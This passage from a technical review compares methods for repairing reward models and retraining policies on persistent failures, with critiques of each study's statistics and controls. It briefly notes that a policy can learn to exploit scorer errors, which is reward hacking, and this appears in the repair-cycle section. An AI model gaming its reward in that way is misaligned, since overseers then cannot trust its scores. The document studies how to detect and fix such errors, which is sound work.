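Pathmanathan and Huang used RRM as a baseline for REFORM. They paired each new good answer from the search with the original rejected answer, and each new bad answer with the original preferred one. They then trained a reward model from scratch on the original and new pairs.

| Dataset | Original pairs | With REFORM | With RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 |
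| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 |

(The body of the paper gives 75,077 original pairs for BeaverTails instead of 73,907.)

The difference is large, but the figures in both augmented columns appear to be calculated rather than counted. The RRM totals are exactly eight times the original ones, which is the result of adding a random half of the 14 new pairs per original pair and skipping the filter. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the filtered dataset was about 3.4 times the size of the original. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much data RRM needs, and the unfiltered version may also perform differently.

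The REFORM totals are 1.1 times the original ones, rounded down. Since the search started from 5% of the pairs, this would mean two new pairs for every selected pair. Both searches would have to succeed every time, even though the search on test examples often failed to find a bad answer that scored high. Success should be even harder on the selected pairs, which have the largest margins. Perhaps the table gives the maximum number of new pairs. Or perhaps Pathmanathan and Huang also kept answers that didn't reverse the ranking, in which case some of the new pairs would not contain a failure.

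To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model change the preferred answers in the test set in four ways: by adding unnecessary text, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. The rejected answers stayed the same. They measured the proportion of the reward model's accuracy that each change destroyed:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

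On average, REFORM's drop was smaller than that of both the ordinary reward model and RRM. The search did not specifically target these four changes, so the result suggests that the benefit extends beyond the exact answers in the training data. The exception was capitalisation, where REFORM did slightly worse even though one of the failures the search had found was a refusal with stray capitals. Finding an example of a failure evidently doesn't guarantee that retraining will fix that kind of failure.

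The drop in accuracy can also mislead when it is reported without the accuracy itself. A reward model that guesses at random has an accuracy of about 50% before and after any change, so its drop is about zero and it looks robust.

REFORM's accuracy on unchanged answers stayed close to the original, at 62.69% compared with 63.28% on Anthropic HH and 67.01% compared with 68.75% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, the differences amount to three pairs on the first dataset and about nine on the second. Both are smaller than the standard error of a single accuracy, about 2 points.

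Both reward models ranked the same pairs, so a more sensitive test would count the pairs that only one of them ranked correctly. A difference of nine pairs would be statistically significant only if there were about 21 such pairs or fewer, which is unlikely for two separately trained models. So there is no good evidence that accuracy fell, but it could have fallen by a point or two.

How the new pairs are used in training matters far more. On BeaverTails, fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy from 68.75% to 51.51%. Adding a penalty that kept its internal representations close to the original ones raised this only to 52.32%. This may be because every new pair is meant to reverse one of the reward model's rankings, so a model trained only on such pairs can fit them all by reversing its scores across the board. Including the original pairs prevents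 this, so developers should mix them with the new ones.

Pathmanathan and Huang also used the new reward model to train policies with two algorithms and to pick the best of 16 answers. A judge model rated the resulting answers slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model. But the judge gave complete refusals the best mark, so its scores don't show whether the answers became more useful.

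Neither baseline tests whether the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss were the right ones to start from. REFORM differs from RRM in its selection rule, generator and number of new pairs, and any of these could explain its better robustness. Running the same search from a random 5% would isolate the effect of the selection rule.

### Low margins or low losses

The strongest case for a different starting point comes from Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*. They argue that new data should go to pairs whose margin is close to zero, because the reward model is least certain about them. In each round of training, MARS calculates the margin Δᵢ of every pair and gives pair i a share qᵢ of the budget for new answers:

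qᵢ = exp(−τ|Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(−τ|Δⱼ|)

The parameter τ controls how strongly the budget concentrates on small margins. MARS then paraphrases the preferred and the rejected answer and pairs every version of one with every version of the other. With two paraphrases of each, there are three versions of each answer and so nine pairs, eight of them new.

The argument for small margins rests on the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, the data determines the model's parameters precisely. If the loss is almost flat, many different parameters fit about equally well. For a single pair, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin is

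σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ))

This is largest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.25. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that low-margin pairs dominate the average curvature if the pairs are varied enough. The table gives an example with four pairs and τ = 1.

| Margin | Loss | Push | Curvature | Share of the MARS budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 82.6% |
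| 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 13.7% |
| 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 1.8% |

MARS would spend most of its budget on the pair with a margin of −0.2. REFORM would start its search from the pair with a margin of 4.0, because that pair has the lowest loss. Neither would prioritize the pair with a margin of −4.0, where the reward model disagrees most strongly with the label. MARS treats this pair the same as the one with a margin of 4.0, because its formula uses the absolute value of the margin. MARS therefore mostly targets uncertainty and adds very little data for confident mistakes, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues present it as a way to target the reward model's failures.

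The curvature argument also doesn't account for wrong labels. Swapping a pair's label changes the sign of its margin but not its curvature. Wrong labels therefore increase the average curvature as much as right ones do, and the parameters become more precisely determined around the wrong values. The new pairs also aren't independent evidence, because nine pairs made from one human judgement still contain only one judgement about which answer is better. They train the reward model to ignore differences in wording, which can be valuable, but the curvature doesn't measure this.

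REFORM justifies choosing low-loss pairs by citing earlier evidence that they strongly influence what a reward model learns. That evidence comes from a paper on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. A pair with a loss of 0.02 has little effect on training as it stands, but reversing its label would raise the loss to 3.9 and the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference from 0.02 to 0.98. REFORM does something similar when it replaces one answer with a new one that reverses the ranking.

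The two methods produce training data that differ less than their selection rules suggest. REFORM starts from pairs that are easy for the reward model but tries to add pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while MARS starts from hard pairs and adds variations of them. The methods differ more in how much they rely on the labels being correct. REFORM relies on its helper model to write answers of the intended class, while MARS relies on the human label being right even where the reward model scores the two answers almost equally.

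*MARS* reports that its method achieved higher accuracy than no augmentation, uniform augmentation and West-of-N, using a small reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and a dataset of safety preferences. Uniform augmentation spreads the new data evenly across all pairs, like the thin group in the design above. West-of-N pairs the best-scoring and worst-scoring of several answers to a prompt, so it favours clear differences. *MARS* also reports that two policies of about 1 billion parameters won more comparisons after training with its reward model. The title of the revised version includes "Margin and Semantic-Aware", which suggests that small margins are no longer the only criterion.

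### Whether low-margin labels can be trusted

Other researchers are wary of small margins. Liu and colleagues trained RRM on a dataset whose compilers had removed pairs with similar scores because such pairs are more likely to be mislabeled. If MARS makes eight new pairs from one mislabeled pair, the reward model trains on the same mistake nine times.

How serious this is depends on why the margin is small, which can't be determined from the margin alone. A well-calibrated reward model's predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each answer, so a margin of zero means that people are evenly split and a second annotator would reverse the label half the time. In that case the margin is correct and there is no weakness to repair. Training on many copies of the label would teach the model a preference that people don't have. But a poorly trained reward model may also give a margin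 near zero to a pair on which everyone agrees, because it hasn't learned the difference between the answers. Then the label is probably right and more data should help.

Negative margins raise a similar problem. Suppose 10% of 10,000 pairs have a wrong label, and a reward model ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, with errors that are unrelated to the label errors.

| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
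|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | 7,200, positive margin | 1,800, negative margin |
| **Label wrong** | 800, negative margin | 200, positive margin |

Of the 2,600 pairs with a negative margin, 800 (31%) have a wrong label. Making five new pairs from each of the 2,600 would add 13,000 pairs, 4,000 of them with wrong labels. If the developer had picked 2,600 pairs at random, about 1,300 of the new labels would be wrong, so targeting the disagreements triples the share of errors in the new data. If the reward model ranked 90% of pairs correctly, half of the disagreements would be labeling errors.

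The objection is sound and becomes more serious as the reward model improves, but it doesn't refute the gains that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report. Their reward model was small, so many of its low margins may have reflected things it had not yet learned rather than real ambiguity. The same method could do worse with a stronger reward model or noisier labels, though using the absolute margin at least keeps the budget away from large negative margins, where wrong labels are especially common.

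The same problem affects the SEAM experiment. By the rough estimate discussed earlier, people preferred the borrowed answer in about a fifth of Stack Exchange contrast pairs. If Lu and colleagues' new pairs were similar, about one in five trained the reward model on the wrong preference. The share could be higher among the selected prompts, because a good borrowed answer lowers a prompt's SEAM score. The augmentation still helped, so a method can evidently work despite some wrong labels.

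One response is to avoid doubtful pairs. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair with a small margin according to at least one of several sources. These sources include an ordinary reward model and the implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under a trained policy to its probability under the reference model. The paper also shows that a pair with a large margin under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about equally well on RewardBench.

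Its purpose is to choose data for training a policy, where developers may be able to leave out doubtful pairs without losing much. A developer repairing a reward model would lose more, because some of those pairs expose the weakness. Comparing reward models could still help. If the model under repair gives a pair a small margin and another model gives it a large margin that matches the label, the first model probably has something to learn from the pair. If both margins are small, the pair is more likely to be ambiguous. This check would miss some cases, because two models trained on similar data can share a weakness.

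*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) keeps the doubtful pairs but lowers the margin that training aims for on them, which has a similar effect to replacing a definite label with a probability. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a definite label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin. If the label is instead that 70% of people prefer an answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and rises beyond that. New pairs made from a doubtful original could be given the same kind of label, so that extra copies would pull the margin towards 0.85 instead of continually increasing it.

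*RLTHF* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by sending the hard pairs to human annotators instead of relying on automatic labels. In the example with 10,000 pairs, accurate annotators who reviewed the 2,600 disagreements would find 800 of the 1,000 wrong labels, compared with about 260 if they reviewed 2,600 random pairs. Reviewing the disagreements would also confirm 1,800 real mistakes by the reward model, which are the pairs a developer would want to make new data from. It would miss the 200 pairs on which the reward model and the label are both wrong.

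When people really disagree about which response in a pair is better, another opinion doesn't settle the question. The developer could instead label the pair with a probability estimated from several annotators' judgments, or leave the pair out of the augmentation.

### The published comparisons side by side

Of the four augmentation experiments in the table, only the one by Lu and colleagues compares the selected prompts with a random selection of the same size. The gains can't be ranked because each experiment used different models, data and measures.

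| Method | Selection rule | Data added | Control | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, by Lu and colleagues | The 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores | Five examples per prompt for each model | A random 20%, and all prompts | 4% according to the abstract, probably over random selection; about equal to using all prompts |
| RRM, by Liu and colleagues | New pairs on which the predicted probability is off by at least 0.2 | About 1.7 million pairs, added to 700,000 | No augmentation, and ODIN | RewardBench accuracy up from 80.61% to 84.15%, but lower on reasoning |
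| REFORM, by Pathmanathan and Huang | The 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, then new answers that reverse the ranking | 10% more pairs, according to the published totals | No augmentation, and RRM | Smaller average drop under four kinds of changes, but slightly worse with capitals; no clear change in ordinary accuracy |
| MARS, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues | More data for pairs with a margin near zero | Paraphrases, up to a fixed budget in each round | No augmentation, uniform augmentation, and West-of-N | Higher accuracy and more wins for the trained policies |

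## Retraining the policy on the problems it keeps failing

If an audit finds nothing wrong with the scorer or the task, the low scores are correct and the policy needs new data. Most research on this case uses mathematics problems with a verifier. Repeating a failed problem does little, because the policy has nothing to learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Developers therefore look for other problems that require the same skills and that the policy can sometimes solve.

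### Too hard or rarely solved

If the policy solves a problem with probability p and its rollouts are independent, the chance that n rollouts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True success rate | 8 rollouts all fail | 64 rollouts all fail | 100 rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 73% | 61% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | Almost never |

If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will usually fail, and the problem will look unsolvable. Eight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, and no number of failures proves that the policy can never solve the problem.

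Only problems that the policy fails on all of its first eight rollouts need more. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, a different team from SEAM's) screened about 78,000 mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model failed all eight attempts on 6.3% of them. Running another 92 rollouts on each of these problems would take about 450,000 rollouts, compared with 624,000 for the first screening.

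They also gave the model eight fresh attempts at about 1,250 problems it had failed eight times, without any training in between. It solved 9.5% of them at least once. A developer who retrains a policy and then counts how many old failures it solves should subtract this share first.

Some rollouts fail only because the policy reaches the response limit before it finishes. On a harder subset of the problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of all-fail problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. The log should therefore record whether each rollout finished.

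Sampling more rollouts per problem lets the policy learn from some of the problems it rarely solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the problems would give no gradient because their rollouts all fail or all pass. With 64 rollouts, the share falls to 17%, but sampling takes eight times the compute.

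With ordinary training, a policy learns to solve a minority of the hardest problems. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found 147 problems in a set of 2,000 that Qwen3-1.7B failed to solve in 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the whole set, the policy still failed more than 75% of them in eight attempts. It may have learned to solve the others by practicing on easier problems. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes this as the only way to make progress under standard GRPO on prompts where every attempt fails. A rare success during training could also have helped.

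### How SwS makes new problems from failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, use persistent failures to decide which new problems to write. The name stands for "Self-aware Weakness-driven problem Synthesis", and the method has seven steps:

1. **Preliminary training.** The policy trains for 200 steps with GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem. The training code records its accuracy on every problem in each pass through the data.
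2. **Marking failures.** A problem counts as a failure if accuracy never reaches 50% and the trend over time is downward.
3. **Extracting concepts.** A language model lists the concepts behind each failed problem, such as "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space". The concepts stay grouped by category, such as algebra or geometry.
4. **Writing problems.** The method combines concepts from the same category, favouring those that often occur together or have similar meanings. A language model writes a problem for each combination. Categories with higher failure rates get proportionally more problems.
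5. **Checking quality and finding answers.** Other models reject badly written problems. A reasoning model then answers each remaining problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the key if it makes up at least half of the responses.
6. **Filtering for difficulty.** The policy from step 1 tries each problem, and the method keeps those it solves 25% to 75% of the time.
7. **Augmented training.** The policy trains for another 600 steps on the original problems and 40,000 new ones.

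The method includes a preliminary run because an untrained base model fails many problems that it can quickly learn to solve. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, step 2 marked 1,905 of 17,545 problems. Liang and colleagues then started from a budget of one million new problems, and the quality check alone rejected 78% of those that reached it.

As printed, the rule in step 2 leaves out the problems that the policy never solves, although the paper's description includes them. The formula requires a slope below zero, but the trend is flat when accuracy is zero in every pass. The slope is also noisy. If the policy's true success rate on a problem stays at 20%, the measured trend will point downward about half the time by chance. Anyone reusing the rule should probably include flat trends.

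The difficulty filter also removes many wrong answer keys, since the policy will rarely produce the same wrong answer as the key. Liang and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with known answers, using a weaker model to write the keys. That model answered 80.6% of the problems correctly in single attempts. They then kept only the problems on which the weaker model was consistent and the policy agreed with it at least a quarter of the time. Of the remaining keys, 97.5% were right, but the filtering had removed nearly a fifth of the problems, leaving 407.

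### How much SwS improved the policies

Liang and colleagues compared SwS with policies that continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's school problems to the American competition AIME. The paper's averages use one attempt at each AIME problem, while the last column uses the paper's AIME results averaged over 32 attempts.

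| Policy | Original problems only | With SwS | Gain | Gain with 32 AIME attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9% | 58.3% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7% | 68.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The two AIME sets contain only 30 problems each, so a single attempt is a poor measure. On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter policy gained 33.3 points when measured on one attempt but 7.2 points when measured over 32 attempts. The overall improvement is still substantial when measured over 32 attempts.

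The 7-billion-parameter policy also solved more of the problems it had previously failed than the control did. The largest difference was 20%, in intermediate algebra. Both policies had the same chance to benefit from fresh attempts, so luck doesn't explain the improvement over the control.

The control trained for as many steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. But 40,000 extra problems of suitable difficulty could explain them, whatever the topic. Liang and colleagues would have had to run the same procedure with concepts from random problems to find out whether taking them from failed problems mattered.

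The gains also depend heavily on the models that write and answer the problems. When a 14-billion-parameter policy handled every step itself, the average score rose by only 1.2 points, or 0.4 with 32 AIME attempts. The policy solved nearly half of its own problems in every rollout.

### Matched problems against random ones

Liang and colleagues tested targeting directly, but with existing problems instead of new ones. They took 915 problems that the 7-billion-parameter policy kept failing and converted them and the problems in Big-Math into vectors. Within each category, they picked the Big-Math problems whose vectors were closest to that of a failed problem, for a total of 40,000. The control added 40,000 random Big-Math problems.

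The policy trained on matched problems did better on the full set of benchmarks and on the competition problems, although the paper shows this only in charts. The charts also suggest that this happened because the policy trained on random problems soon solved many of them in every rollout and could learn nothing more from those.

The matched problems may therefore have helped because they were harder, rather than because they covered the right topics. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues added 40,000 easy, medium or hard synthetic problems. The easy ones gave the best results at first, but progress soon stopped. The hard ones, which the policy solved in one to four of eight attempts, kept improving it for the longest. Comparing the matched problems with a random selection of the same difficulty would have separated the two explanations.

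Later work with random controls finds smaller benefits from targeting. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) reports an average score of 55.66 for its baseline and 62.38 for a version that makes new examples from random training examples. It lists the random version as 1.79 below what is presumably the full, failure-guided method. If so, the random version achieved about four-fifths of the full method's gain over the baseline.

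*IndustryLLM* (2026) offers a nearly ideal comparison, except that it tests continued pretraining on industrial documents rather than reinforcement learning. One model trained on 25,000 question-and-answer pairs about topics it had failed, and another trained on 25,000 pairs sampled uniformly, with the same number of tokens. The model trained on failed topics won only 51.6% of comparisons.

In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) use failed rollouts to choose pretraining text. They look for short phrases that are common in these rollouts, such as "let's recheck", and retrieve documents that contain them. They then train the base model on 35 million tokens of this text before reinforcement learning. The control uses the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

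The targeted text did better in 10 of 11 settings, but most of these were run only once, and one of the wins required a larger budget of 100 million tokens. Among settings with repeated runs, the largest gain over the neutral-text control was on GSM8K, where accuracy was 38.2% with targeted text, 36.2% with neutral text and 37.4% with no extra text. The gain over no extra text was 0.8 points, less than the typical variation between runs of about one point.

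The repair also didn't work quite as intended. After training on the targeted text, the policy wrote "Let's recheck" in 2,166 rollouts, up from 591, but the success rate of those rollouts rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Missing skills improved much more. Rollouts in which a larger policy mentioned "the inverse of A" went from never succeeding to succeeding half the time. Wang and Chen acknowledge that they can't attribute the overall gain to the diagnosed failures alone.

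*Socratic-SWE* (2026) builds tasks from a coding agent's own records and reports a gain of 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 4.4 for the best competing system that generates its own tasks. The two systems differ in more than how they choose tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much targeting helps. OpenAI's audit also found faults in the benchmark.

### When the new problems are too hard

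Problems generated from the policy's failures are often unsuitable for training. In SwS, only about 35% of the problems that reached the difficulty filter passed it, and the largest groups among the rest were problems the policy always solved or never solved. Some of the hardest problems were impossible. In one of the paper's examples, D is the midpoint of BC, but BD is also 3 longer than DC. The policy never matched the answer key for this problem, so the filter would have removed the problem.

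Lu, Kumar and colleagues studied this difficulty with the 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times. They had a stronger model write direct variations, but only 31.7% were usable, meaning that the policy solved them in one to seven of eight attempts and finished at least one correct answer within the limit. More than half of the failed problems produced no usable variation.

MagicBeanStalk first breaks a failed problem into up to three easier ones, and breaks those down in turn. It keeps a breakdown only if seeing the solved parts helps a model solve the whole problem. It then writes harder versions of the smallest parts and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original. This produced at least one usable problem for 74.7% of the failed problems, compared with 43.8% for varying them directly.

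Much of that difference comes from how much computation each method used. In a smaller test with 64 failed problems, direct variation used slightly more computation than MagicBeanStalk and found a problem of suitable difficulty for 56 of them, compared with 48 for MagicBeanStalk. But a judge model rated many of the variations as too similar to the original. Direct variation produced a problem that was new, required the same reasoning and had the right difficulty for only 13 of the 64, compared with 28 for MagicBeanStalk.

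The researchers also trained policies on similar amounts of data derived from the same mix of failed and partly solved problems. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 65.3% with the original problems, 63.9% with direct variations and 69.2% with MagicBeanStalk. Training on direct variations was therefore no better than training on the original problems, even after filtering for difficulty.

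In longer runs, the policies trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens and then took eight benchmarks with different limits.

| Training data | Accuracy with 16,000 tokens | Accuracy with 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3% | 75.9% |
| Existing problems with mixed results | 67.1% | 72.0% |
| Direct variations | 66.4% | 75.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6% | 77.4% |

Selecting existing problems that the policy sometimes solves achieved most of the gain at 16,000 tokens. Doubling the token limit shrank MagicBeanStalk's advantage over the untrained policy from 8.3 points to 1.5, which suggests that the policy had mainly learned to finish sooner. But on 47 especially hard competition problems, it kept a lead of about 11 points at both limits, so it seems to have gained some ability too. The researchers didn't apply the same construction to randomly chosen problems, so it's unclear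 how much starting from failures contributed.

Another remedy is to keep the failed problem and make it easier with a hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures as

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight rollouts, a hint that raises the success rate from 2% to 20% raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 83%. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that after an all-fail group, guided rollouts are more likely to produce a success than the same number of extra unguided ones whenever their success rate is higher. A hint can also be too strong. *AutoScaffold* (2026) points out that a group in which every rollout succeeds gives no gradient either.

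Zhu and Han used the opening steps of a stronger model's solution as hints for their 147 unsolved problems. Without hints, the policy solved 2.2% of them in eight attempts. It solved 34.0% with a quarter of the steps and 85.4% with all of them. The policy must eventually work without hints, so their method gradually withdraws them. It shows a random number of steps, up to a maximum for each problem. When at least half of the rollouts succeed with fewer steps, the smaller number becomes the new maximum, which never rises.

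After training on 128 of these problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000. For a smaller policy, the averages were 34.0% and 31.3%. Both methods used the same number of training steps, so training on the unsolved problems required less data but not less computation. However, only the policies trained on unsolved problems received hints from a stronger model. Training on 128 random problems with the same hints would show whether the improvement came from the choice of problems or from the hints.

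## Repeating the diagnosis as the policy changes

A diagnosis describes one policy at one point in training, so weaknesses found at step 100 may not be the ones that matter at step 1,000. When training resumes, the policy's answers change and look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from. Lu and colleagues listed the worst prompts for different model pairs, and the lists shared only 64 to 72% of their entries. Scorer errors also make up a growing share of the rejected answers as a policy improves.

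### Why more of the same data may not help

A larger preference dataset seems an obvious remedy, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data can leave the problem in place. In the standard recipe, people compare answers from the fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning, here called π¹. With enough comparisons, the reward model reaches the parameters θ° that best fit human preferences on π¹'s answers. A later policy πⁱ needs the parameters θ* that fit best on its own answers. If Lᵢ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers from πⁱ, then by definition

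Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

More answers from π¹ bring the reward model closer to θ°, not to θ*. This argument assumes that no parameters reproduce human preferences exactly, since parameters that did would be best for both policies. The assumption almost certainly holds for real reward models.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that longer is worse. If nearly all of π¹'s answers have 50 to 150 words, it learns that longer is better, and a million more pairs of this kind wouldn't change that. When the policy starts writing 300-word answers, the reward model still scores longer answers higher, although people now prefer shorter ones.

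The correction gives more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = [πⁱ(y₊ | x) · πⁱ(y₋ | x)] / [π¹(y₊ | x) · π¹(y₋ | x)]

In the example, reweighting would make the few pairs with answers of more than 200 words count for more, which could reverse the reward model's preference. It requires no new answers or labels. But it can't help if the dataset contains no such pairs, so it can't replace an audit of the current policy's answers.

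For long answers, w can be extremely large or small, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model, change the KL penalty to measure the distance from the latest policy instead of from π¹, and reset the optimiser and the value function. The value function is a network that predicts rewards in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm they use in most of their experiments.

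A larger reward model stood in for people, both labelling the training pairs and judging the final answers. On a summarisation task, a policy of 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with the new method, averaged over three seeds. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. A further experiment with one seed separates the changes:

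| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Resets only | 60.0% |
| New KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from the new KL reference, which is unsurprising because the flattened weights hardly differ from one another. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for reweighting, but the argument about stale data doesn't depend on them.

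### How quickly a scorer goes out of date

To measure how a scorer's accuracy changes as the policy changes, researchers need to know which of the policy's answers are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, could check this because they trained the policy on mathematics problems with an answer key. They recorded which of the 25,600 answers in each run matched the key, but did not give this information to the judges that supplied the rewards. Their employer, FuturixAI, built one of those judges.

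Both judges used the same 27-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. The ordinary judge's estimate came from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, while FuturixAI's came from an added output layer trained to make decisions. The researchers calibrated both judges on 1,024 answers from other language models and then froze them.

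| Measure during training | FuturixAI's judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Ranked the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, across ten bands of probability. Both judges undervalued correct answers, but the gap for FuturixAI's judge stayed almost level for all 100 steps. But the policy hadn't changed much by then, with its accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 72.2% to 76.8%, so this single run is weak evidence of what would happen in longer training. The policy trained with the ordinary judge reached 75.5%, and the difference between the two policies could be due to chance.

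Changing the problems hurt the judge's calibration more than changing the policy did. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, FuturixAI's judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, although only 17% were. It had previously underestimated accuracy slightly, but now clearly overestimated it. Even so, at a threshold of 0.5 it accepted only 65% of the correct answers, so a judge that overestimates accuracy on average can still produce many false negatives. A developer who adds problems based on the policy's failures, as in SwS, should therefore check the scorer again even if the policy has barely changed. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

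### The repair cycle

Developers can combine the methods from the earlier sections into a cycle:

1. Freeze a checkpoint. Save the policy, the scorer and the state of the optimiser, so that every later comparison uses the same models.
2. Sample new rollouts. Use one set of prompts that stays the same in every round and a random selection of the current training prompts. The first set shows how the policy's answers have changed, and the second reflects what it is training on now.
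3. Rank the answers to each prompt and audit a random sample of the low-scoring ones. Audit some high-scoring answers too, to find false positives.
4. Repair the cause. This may mean a new parsing rule, a corrected task or new preference pairs, mixed with the reward model's original data.
5. Recheck the scorer. Run the old and repaired versions on judged answers from earlier rounds and on new answers that played no part in the repair.
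6. Resume training, with the repaired scorer if it passed. If the policy has already learned to exploit the error, an earlier checkpoint may be a better place to restart.

The more sensitive test suggested for REFORM also suits step 5. It counts the pairs that only one version ranks correctly. The numbers below are invented.

| Judged pairs | Old version right | Repaired version right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
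|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from earlier rounds | 170 | 164 | 6 | 12 |
| 200 from the current policy | 140 | 160 | 30 | 10 |

The repair clearly helps with the current policy's answers. On the earlier pairs, a split of 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). But if most of the 12 newly wrong pairs share a feature, such as a short correct answer, the repair has probably created a new weakness.

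### When to start the next round

Ackermann and colleagues got a worse policy when they retrained the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000. They suspect that the value function, which starts over at each retraining, had too little time to become accurate. GRPO has no value function, so it avoids this problem.

A fixed schedule can also miss a sudden change. If most training prompts have no answer key, the developer could mix in some that have one and track the gap between average reward and true accuracy. Small changes in this gap are hard to see in a single step. The average squared error of FuturixAI's judge was 0.077, so with 256 independent answers per step the gap would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Averaging over ten steps would reduce this to about 0.5 points. The real uncertainty is larger because several answers share a prompt.

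Longer answers are a less reliable warning, because answers can grow even when the policy isn't exploiting a bias towards length. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens when FuturixAI's judge supplied the reward, and to 1,049 tokens when the answer key did.

Another warning sign is that every answer in a group gets nearly the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that uses this sign to start repairs automatically. A language model writes a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each prompt, and a small frozen judge scores the answers against it. RACE tracks the share of groups whose scores are both high and nearly equal. When a running average of this share passes a threshold, RACE stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer until the rubrics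 stop improving.

After the same number of policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks. A version with fixed phases, alternating between 50 steps of policy training and 50 of rubric training, scored 71.3, and one with random phase lengths scored 71.4. RACE also switched more often than the fixed version, with target lengths of 25 and 12 steps, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of timing. RACE's trigger ignores groups that all score low. A developer looking for false negatives would need a separate alert for these groups, because a new answer format that the scorer can't read could suddenly make them more common.

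### Sorting the policy's answers automatically

RACE also decides what to do with each group of eight rollouts:

| Scores | Answers | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Any | Trains the policy on them |
| Nearly equal | Similar in wording and meaning | Leaves them out |
| Nearly equal | Varied | Leaves them out of policy training and stores a pair for rubric training |

It compares the answers' wording by counting distinct three-token sequences, and their meaning by comparing their vectors. The last row lists candidates for an audit, but it doesn't prove that the rubric is at fault, because eight varied answers can be equally good or equally wrong.

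For rubric training, RACE stores two answers from the group and their old margin. (The printed formula selects the two lowest-scoring answers, presumably a misprint for the highest and the lowest.) A new rubric then earns

new margin / max(|old margin|, 0.05)

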